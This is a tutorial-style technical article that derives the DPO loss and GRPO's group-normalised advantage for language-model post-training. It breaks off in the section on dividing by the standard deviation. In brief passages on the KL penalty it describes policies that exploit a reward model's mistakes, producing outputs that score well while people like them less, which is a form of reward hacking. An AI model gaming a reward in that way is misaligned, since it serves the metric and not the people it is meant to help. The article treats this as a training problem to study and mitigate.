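# Direct preference optimisation and group-relative policy optimisation: how each is derived and when to use it

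## The problem both methods solve

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are algorithms for further training a large language model that can already predict text and follow instructions. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model preferred one response. GRPO has the model answer each prompt several times, scores the answers, and makes the above-average ones more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) introduced DPO. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced GRPO as part of work on a language model for mathematics at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

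Both methods belong to post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on raw text. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning account for 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing at the end of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

### The probability of a response

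A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write roughly as follows, for a prompt x and a response y of m tokens:

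π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_θ(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

θ stands for the model's weights, and the policy π_θ is the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely: 200 tokens at 0.9 each come to about 7 in 10 billion. The algorithms therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and with ratios between two models' probabilities for the same response. These ratios are easier to interpret than the probabilities themselves, since a ratio of 2 means that one model is twice as likely as the other to write exactly that text.

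### What imitation leaves undone

The normal stage before DPO or GRPO is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of example responses, token by token. SFT works well, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that its objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to reproduce every example, including the bad ones. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

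To measure what further training could add, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned models to summarise Reddit posts and then trained them on human judgements of which summary was better. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but their 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of comparisons against the human text after a correction for length. The team could not afford to spend the same labelling effort on better demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how well a model could do by imitating excellent examples.

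A model can do better than its own examples in this way because judging is often easier than writing. Most people can pick the better of two summaries faster than they can write a good one. The gap can be much wider in mathematics and programming. *RLSR* (2025) gives the example of algorithm design, where a judge can test a program on many inputs, while the model has to work out the algorithm.

Training a scoring network on preference pairs and then using it to train the policy usually works better than training the policy directly on the preferred text. The reason is not obvious, because fitting a scoring network to the pairs cannot add information and may lose some. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions, both approaches produce the same policy if the scoring network and the policy can represent the same set of reward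 functions. The paper also tests several explanations for the practical difference on summarisation. It finds the least evidence against the hypothesis that the rule for scoring is simpler than the rule for writing, so a network learns it more easily from the same data. This hypothesis has some support, and it predicts that a scoring network gives no advantage on tasks where judging a response is as hard as producing one.

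### Kinds of feedback

In a prompt from Zeng and colleagues, a user asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. In a second prompt, a user asks for 17 × 24.

The email has no right answer to look up, but a developer can collect comparisons. For example, a labeller compares a reply that apologises and proposes a new deadline with one that advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it, and marks the first as better. A second language model can also do the marking, using written guidelines. Either way, the result is a preference pair. These labels are noisy. In the summarisation work, researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

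Comparisons are also used to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Once trained, a reward model can score any number of new email replies without a labeller. Its scores reflect both noise in the labellers' choices and the model's own errors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons were not used in training 69.6% of the time.

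The multiplication needs none of this, because a short program can compare the model's final answer with 408 and return 1 or 0. Such a verifiable reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but someone still has to write the checker carefully, because a correct answer to another problem may appear as 2/4, 1/2 or 0.5. The program also checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches 408 through two cancelling mistakes earns the full reward.

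The kind of feedback used for a prompt isn't fixed. For the multiplication, a developer could ask people to compare two solutions, or pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and treat the correct one as preferred. There are fewer options for the email reply because no program can check it.

### The shared objective

Whatever its source, write the feedback as a reward r(x, y). Both derivations start from the same goal:

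maximise over θ:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward when prompts come from the training set and responses come from the policy itself. The second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures the distance:

KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ],  with y sampled from π_θ

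To estimate the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, one samples responses from the policy, subtracts each response's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy, and averages the differences. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and swapping the models generally changes its value. Because the average is over the policy's responses, the penalty is large when the policy favours text that the reference model would hardly ever write.

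The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference model, relative to reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a 50% chance. With β = 1, the best policy gives A a 73% chance; beyond that point, the KL penalty grows faster than the expected reward. With β = 10, the best policy gives A only a 52.5% chance, and with β = 0.1, more than 99.99%. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

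When β is too small, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model under different penalties and asked labellers to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model still predicted that people would like them. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The policy can also collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes.

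If β is too large, training improves the model little. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to try to restore the performance their model had lost on reading-comprehension tests, but the reward fell significantly and the performance never fully recovered. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which tested a range of β values on a one-billion-parameter summariser, notes that the penalty applies equally to every departure from the reference model, including useful ones.

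When rewards come from automatic checks, there is no reward model to exploit, so the case for the penalty is weaker. In a small experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty kept the policy close to the reference model's mixture of good and bad ways to pass the check. Many recipes for reasoning models and agents now set β to zero, including those for the large open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10*. Lambert also reports that in a project on agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward, so the team dropped it. With β = 0, however, GRPO solves only the first half of the shared problem, maximising reward, and nothing in the objective refers to the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can allow catastrophic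 forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

### The pipeline that both methods simplify

Before DPO, the standard way to pursue this objective had three stages. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

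The third stage is the most complicated. At each step the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. PPO then needs to measure how good each score was for its prompt. A correct answer should change the policy more if the policy usually fails the question than if it nearly always gets it right. So PPO trains another network, the value network, to predict the score to expect from each point in the response. The advantage is the actual outcome minus this prediction. PPO, a policy-gradient method, updates the policy in small steps, making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

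Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, counts four networks in total: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. In the summarisation work, the policy, reward model and value network were all the same size, and reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

DPO removes the reward model, the value network, and the loop of sampling and scoring. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy can be trained directly on the preference pairs, with a loss much like an ordinary classifier's, to optimise the same objective. Training needs only the policy and the reference model.

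GRPO keeps the reinforcement learning loop but removes the value network. Shao and colleagues objected that this network uses a lot of memory and is hard to train to make accurate predictions at every token, because the reward model usually scores only the finished response. They replaced it with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. This saves memory but requires generating more responses, 64 per question in their main run. If an automatic check supplies the reward and β is zero, the policy is the only network left.

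### Three choices under two names

A developer can decide separately which loss to minimise, where the feedback comes from, and how recently the current model wrote the responses. People often combine these decisions when they describe DPO as the method for human preferences on stored data and GRPO as the method for checkable answers on fresh data.

DPO and GRPO can each learn from a reward model or from a rule that checks answers. In *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, GRPO learned from a reward model, while the DPO runs used pairs labelled by a rule that checked answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran both losses with both kinds of feedback. On chat prompts, GRPO used a reward model's scores directly, and DPO paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. On mathematics problems, a checker marked each answer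 right or wrong, and DPO paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one.

They also quantified the third choice with s, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Offline training generates every response beforehand and never refreshes the model, so s is infinite. Online training refreshes it after every update, so s = 1. Semi-online training lies in between, with s from 5 to 100 in their experiments. A larger s lets the machines that generate responses run for longer without waiting for the machines that update the weights.

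| Work | Loss | Feedback | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO | Human comparisons | Offline |
| Shao and colleagues | DPO | Answer check | Offline |
| Shao and colleagues | GRPO | Reward model | Online |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | DPO | Reward model (chat), answer check (maths) | Offline, semi-online and online |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | GRPO | Reward model (chat), answer check (maths) | Online |

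On-policy data are responses sampled from the current model, while off-policy data come from an older version or a different model. Offline data can start out on-policy, if the SFT model generated them, but they become off-policy as training changes the policy. How recently the data were sampled matters even when the loss stays the same. Shao and colleagues compared two versions of a simpler method that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. The version that kept sampling from the current policy matched the offline version early on, when the policy had hardly changed, and clearly beat it later.

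The choice of loss somewhat restricts the choice of data. The DPO loss doesn't depend on who wrote the two responses, so it can be used with a public dataset of another model's text. GRPO estimates how the policy's own average reward would change, so it needs responses from the current policy or a very recent copy. If online GRPO beats offline DPO, we therefore can't tell whether the loss or the data made the difference, because both changed.

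## Deriving the DPO loss from preference pairs

For any reward function, a short, exact formula gives the policy that maximises the shared objective, which is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Nobody can evaluate this formula for a real language model, but Rafailov and colleagues saw that it can be rearranged to give the reward for which a given policy would be the best. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry model produces the DPO loss.

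### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses from the policy, so they combine into one average to maximise:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],  with y sampled from π

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

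E[ log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the terms in square brackets don't add up to 1 over all responses, so they aren't a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum makes them one. The sum is called the partition function, Z(x), and the resulting distribution is π*:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

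In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is

KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on π, so only the KL divergence affects which policy is best. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (This follows from log t ≤ t − 1. The average of log(π*/π) under π is at most the average of π*/π − 1, which is at most zero.) The best policy is therefore π*.

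In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 0.5:

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(r/β) | π* | β log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.220 | −0.412 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.132 | −0.412 |
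| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.478 | 0.649 | 0.588 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, about 2.278. A and B keep their 5-to-3 ratio because they have the same reward, and C rises from 20% to 65%. This policy scores 0.412 on the objective, compared with 0.2 for the reference model. A policy that always answered C would score only 0.195, because the KL penalty would outweigh the extra reward.

Z takes seconds to work out when there are only three possible responses. But if responses are 200 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the sum has 10^1000 terms, so the formula can't be applied directly.

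### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, shown in the last column of the table. It is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the policy gives it a lower one. Adding β log Z, here 0.412, recovers the original rewards of 0, 0 and 1.

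Computing the implicit reward takes only one pass of each model over the response. The equation still contains Z(x), but this term is the same for every response to a given prompt.

### The loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [ exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

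Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Substituting the expression for r puts β log Z(x) into both rewards, and the subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

The Z(x) terms cancel only when both responses answer the same prompt, because Z(x) depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that the terms also cancel for rankings of more than two responses.

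In the example, the implicit rewards of C and A differ by 0.588 − (−0.412) = 1, which equals the difference in their true rewards. The best policy therefore predicts that labellers will prefer C to A with probability σ(1) = 0.731.

The last step treats the policy under training as the unknown in this equation. Write y⁺ for the chosen response in a pair, y⁻ for the rejected one, and r̂_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) for the policy's implicit reward. Maximum likelihood picks the weights θ under which the observed choices are most probable, which means minimising the average negative log-probability of those choices:

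L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( r̂_θ(x, y⁺) − r̂_θ(x, y⁻) ) ],  with (x, y⁺, y⁻) drawn from the dataset

This is the DPO loss. It is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once before training and then remove that model from memory.

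### The gradient

Write h for the difference in implicit rewards inside σ. The derivative of −log σ(h) with respect to h is −σ(−h), and the reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the rest:

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ( r̂_θ(x, y⁻) − r̂_θ(x, y⁺) ) × ( ∇ log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻ | x) ) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, it can fall even while both responses become less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

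The factor σ(r̂_θ(x, y⁻) − r̂_θ(x, y⁺)) scales each pair's gradient. It is the probability, according to the policy's implicit rewards, that the labeller would have made the opposite choice. The weight is 0.88 if the policy ranks a pair the wrong way round by 2 units of implicit reward, and 0.12 if it ranks the pair correctly by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

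Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model. Every implicit reward is then zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5 and a loss of log 2, about 0.693. This is a useful check on an implementation.

The weights also explain where training stops. Suppose many labellers compare C with A, and 73.1% choose C. When the policy reaches π*, each label for C has a weight of 0.269 and each label for A has a weight of 0.731. The two groups have equal total weight, 0.731 × 0.269, and opposite gradients, so the gradients cancel and the policy stops changing. The average loss on this pair is then 0.582 rather than zero, because no policy can predict which labellers will choose A.

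### What comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the best policy. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, and the extra factor in the policy cancels with the same factor in Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt.

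The DPO paper's main theorem is that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward function of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. In the example, this is the reward function in the table's last column. DPO's implicit rewards can therefore express any preferences that a separate reward model could express under Bradley-Terry.

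Implicit rewards are therefore not comparable across prompts. A response with an implicit reward of 2 on one prompt may be worse than a response with a reward of 0 on another, because preference pairs only compare responses to the same prompt.

### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested the loss in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure both the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

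On the Reddit summarisation task, where no true reward was available, GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. On news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The team had barely tuned β. These results showed that the derivation leads to a working algorithm, but they are weak evidence about which method is better, because there were few runs and PPO is sensitive to its implementation. Developers still adopted DPO quickly, which Lambert credits to its simplicity. He lists Zephyr-β in October 2023, then Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the Tülu models as examples.

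The algebra above is exact, but it assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent π*, and that the pairs cover the responses the policy might give.

### If preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry

Suppose labellers compare a polite, a curt and a rude reply to the same email. They prefer polite to curt by 3 to 1, and curt to rude by 3 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so the model predicts that they prefer polite to rude by 9 to 1. But if labellers pick the wrong button a fifth of the time, no recorded preference can be stronger than 4 to 1. No three scores can then reproduce all three odds, even though the replies still have a clear order.

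Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a general measure of how far preferences depart from Bradley-Terry. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of the preferences around any triangle of responses sum to zero. In the email example they sum to log 3 + log 3 − log 4, or about 0.81. The measure is the average square of this sum over random triangles, and it is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. A larger network reduces error from limited capacity, and more data reduces error from small samples, but neither removes the error from assuming Bradley-Terry when it does not hold.

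DPO's reliance on the Bradley-Terry assumption is not a reason to prefer the older pipeline, because that pipeline's separate reward model normally makes the same assumption. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy even when Bradley-Terry is false. The proof requires that the reward model's loss has a minimum at finite rewards and that the policy can be any distribution.

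In this case, what DPO learns depends on which pairs people compared, even if their opinions stay the same. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to preferences that don't follow one finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the email dataset consists almost entirely of polite-rude pairs, the fitted odds between those two replies are close to 4 to 1. If almost every pair includes the curt reply, they are close to 9 to 1. With β at 0.5, DPO squares these odds, so it multiplies the ratio of polite to rude replies by 16 in the first case and 81 in the second.

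Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that the best policy under the DPO loss is the same for every way of sampling responses if and only if preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Otherwise, the best policy depends on the sampling even with unlimited data. In their analysis, the fitted model matches each response's average win rate against the sampled responses, though it may be wrong about individual pairs. A response that looks good against weak competitors can therefore look mediocre against strong ones. They also show that shifting the sampling slightly towards an even spread, or towards the lowest-scoring response, makes the learned policy less extreme, at least when the gaps between responses are large.

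A developer can make the Bradley-Terry assumption hold through the way preference pairs are generated. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds whenever, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two fixed sources. Some recent datasets come close to this. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. In such data, the best-fitting reward is the log of the ratio between the large model's probability for a response and the small model's. If the small model were also the reference model and β were 1, the best policy under DPO would be the large model. Bradley-Terry can therefore hold even when the reward measures resemblance to a stronger model rather than anyone's preferences.

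### Pairs that always go the same way

The proof that DPO matches the RLHF pipeline excludes cases where the best-fitting rewards are infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that these cases are common, and that in them β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Suppose every labeller prefers y⁺ to y⁻. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference of exactly 100% requires an infinite difference in rewards. The gradient always increases the margin between the two responses, because every label ranks y⁺ higher and the weight on the labels shrinks but never reaches zero. In the limit, the policy never produces y⁻. This happens for every β, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite difference in rewards.

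The underlying preference doesn't have to be unanimous, because the loss depends only on the labels in the dataset. If 80% of people prefer one response and three people chosen at random label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose that response. Every pair looks unanimous if it has only one label.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair, where one response beat both of the others. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy always produced the winning response, whatever the value of β. The older pipeline has some protection because, in practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and lets the KL penalty still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to regularise.

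Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L_IPO(θ) = E[ ( log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) − 1/(2β) )² ]

The margin now has a target, 1/(2β), and overshooting it is penalised as much as falling short. This target arises because IPO uses a different reward, the probability that a response beats a randomly sampled one, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the sampler produces two responses equally often and the first always beats the second. If comparing a response with itself counts as half a win, the first has a reward of ¾ and the second ¼. Dividing the difference, ½, by β gives the target. If the reference model also gives each response a 50% chance, IPO's optimal policy gives the winner 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO's gives it 100% at both values.

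The objection is correct about the minimum of the DPO loss, but real training runs stop long before they reach it because they use small learning rates and few passes over the data. A network that shares its weights across thousands of prompts also can't push every margin to infinity independently. How far a DPO policy moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as β. Lambert describes β as setting the KL distance explicitly, which is only right when labels disagree enough to give the loss a finite minimum.

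IPO's solution depends on how responses are sampled, because its reward is a win rate against those samples. Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of sampling, there are preferences under which IPO doesn't give the highest probability to a response that beats every other one. IPO does order responses correctly if preferences grow steadily stronger with distance in the ranking, as they do under Bradley-Terry.

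Replacing the reference model also weakens β. Some developers train in rounds and use each round's policy as the next round's reference. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry and each round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so k rounds have the same effect as a single round with β/k. In the example with responses A, B and C, the probability of C rises from 0.649 after one round to 0.932 after two and 0.990 after three. Chen and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with all the probability on the top response if the preferences have a sufficiently consistent order. The procedure can oscillate if preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Keeping the original reference model limits both effects. Chen and colleagues simulated these updates on sets of four responses and didn't train language models, so their experiments don't show how many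 rounds a real model can take.

### If the network can't represent the best policy

The derivation finds the best policy among all possible distributions over responses. A real network has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which this makes DPO fail. There are three responses, with rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middling) and 0 (worst). The policy has a single adjustable parameter, θ, and gives these responses probabilities proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1, respectively. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability one third and the average reward is 1. The policy can't make the middling response more likely without making the best one less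 likely.

Suppose nearly all the pairs compare the middling response with the worst. Labellers usually prefer the middling one, and DPO raises θ until the implicit rewards of the two differ by 1, the true difference in reward. At β = 1, this happens at θ = 1. The middling response then has a probability of 0.665, the worst 0.245 and the best only 0.090. The average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.845. If most pairs had compared the best response with the middling one, θ would have moved the other way and the policy would have improved.

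The labels in this example follow Bradley-Terry perfectly, the supply of data is unlimited and the optimiser finds the exact minimum, so the failure comes entirely from the policy's limits combined with an uneven choice of pairs. The older pipeline would have avoided it if its reward model had learned the three rewards correctly, because it would then have optimised the policy's actual average reward. This difference between the two methods disappears only when the policy can express every reward.

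It is harder to say how much this matters for a network with billions of weights. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty discourages offsets that would change the best policy the network can reach. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between DPO (46.6%) and AuxDPO (52.0%) was smaller. The results fit the theory, but the offsets could also help by absorbing noisy labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

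### If the pairs leave responses out

The DPO loss constrains only the responses in the dataset. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, if the pairs compare only A and C, the loss is lowest when C is about 2.96 times as likely as A, the ratio in π*. A policy that answers B 99% of the time and splits the rest between A and C in that ratio has the same loss as π*. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point about IPO.

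The original objective would rule that policy out, since its KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses. DPO never samples from the policy during training, and the penalty enters only through the algebra used to derive the loss. That algebra determines the whole distribution only if the comparisons link every response to the others. No dataset does that for a language model, so the probabilities of responses outside the dataset depend on how the network generalises from its training pairs.

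Rafailov and colleagues reduce the problem by sampling both responses from the SFT model, so that the pairs cover what the policy is likely to generate at first. They suggest fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, and using the result as the reference model, if the responses came from another model that the developer can't access. Neither step helps once the pairs have become off-policy, which is one argument for collecting new pairs during training.

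Broad coverage isn't enough by itself either. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO makes the policy worse even though the starting policy covers all three responses equally.

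## Deriving GRPO's group-normalised advantage

Whereas DPO solves for the best policy analytically, GRPO uses sampled responses to estimate which small change in the weights would raise the average reward, then makes that change. Lambert says policy-gradient algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they keep each update small. GRPO uses PPO's method for keeping updates small.

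### The gradient of the average reward

Leave the KL penalty aside for now. For one prompt x, the average reward is a sum over all possible responses:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y)

The reward of a given response doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient is Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x) r(x, y). This sum has far too many terms to compute. It isn't an average over the policy's responses either, so sampling can't estimate it directly. The log-derivative identity solves this. The derivative of log f is f′/f, so

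∇π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y | x) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

and therefore

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ],  with y sampled from π_θ

This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates it by sampling responses, computing for each one the change in weights that would make it more likely, and averaging these changes, weighted by reward. The formula never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a program that returns 0 or 1. The average reward is then the pass rate p, and ∇J is ∇p.

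### Subtracting a baseline

The estimate is correct on average, but it can be very noisy. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses with rewards of 11 and 10, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the better one. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the other. A single sample gives an estimate of either 5.5 or −5, although the true gradient is 0.25. If we subtract the mean reward, 10.5, from both rewards, either sample gives 0.25.

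Subtracting a number b, the baseline, leaves the average unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled response:

E[ b ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x) = b ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The middle steps use the log-derivative identity again, then the fact that the probabilities always sum to 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) gives the same proof token by token, where the baseline may depend on the prompt and the tokens written so far, but not on the next token.

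The effect on the variance takes one more step. Write s for ∇ log π_θ(y | x) and ‖s‖² for its squared length. The mean of the estimate stays the same, so the baseline affects the variance only through E[ (r − b)² ‖s‖² ]. Expanding the square shows that the variance falls by

b (2b* − b) E[ ‖s‖² ],  where b* = E[ r ‖s‖² ] / E[ ‖s‖² ]

For positive rewards, any baseline between 0 and 2b* lowers the variance, and b* lowers it most. If the length of the gradient is unrelated to the reward, b* is the average reward.

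When reward and gradient length are related, subtracting the average reward can make the gradient estimate noisier. Suppose the two-response policy has a 90% chance of giving the correct response, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Subtracting the average reward of 0.9 raises the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate from 0.03 to 0.24, because the rare wrong response has a gradient nine times as long as the correct one's. A language model can answer a prompt correctly or incorrectly in many ways, so correctness should be much less related to gradient length, and the average reward is the usual baseline.

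### From a value network to a group mean

GRPO estimates this average with the mean reward of the group instead of PPO's value network. The baseline proof doesn't quite cover this, because the group mean includes r_i, the reward of the response whose advantage is being computed.

Fortunately, including r_i only rescales the result. Let b_i be the mean of the other G − 1 rewards. The rewards in the group add up to r_i + (G − 1) b_i, so

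r_i − mean(r) = r_i − [ r_i + (G − 1) b_i ] / G = (G − 1)/G × (r_i − b_i)

The policy samples the other responses independently, so b_i is a valid baseline. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives an unbiased estimate multiplied by (G − 1)/G. This factor is 7/8 for groups of eight and 63/64 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it. Bay and Yearick (2026) give this proof in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, and Liu and colleagues use the same identity. An older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts b_i itself.

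### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

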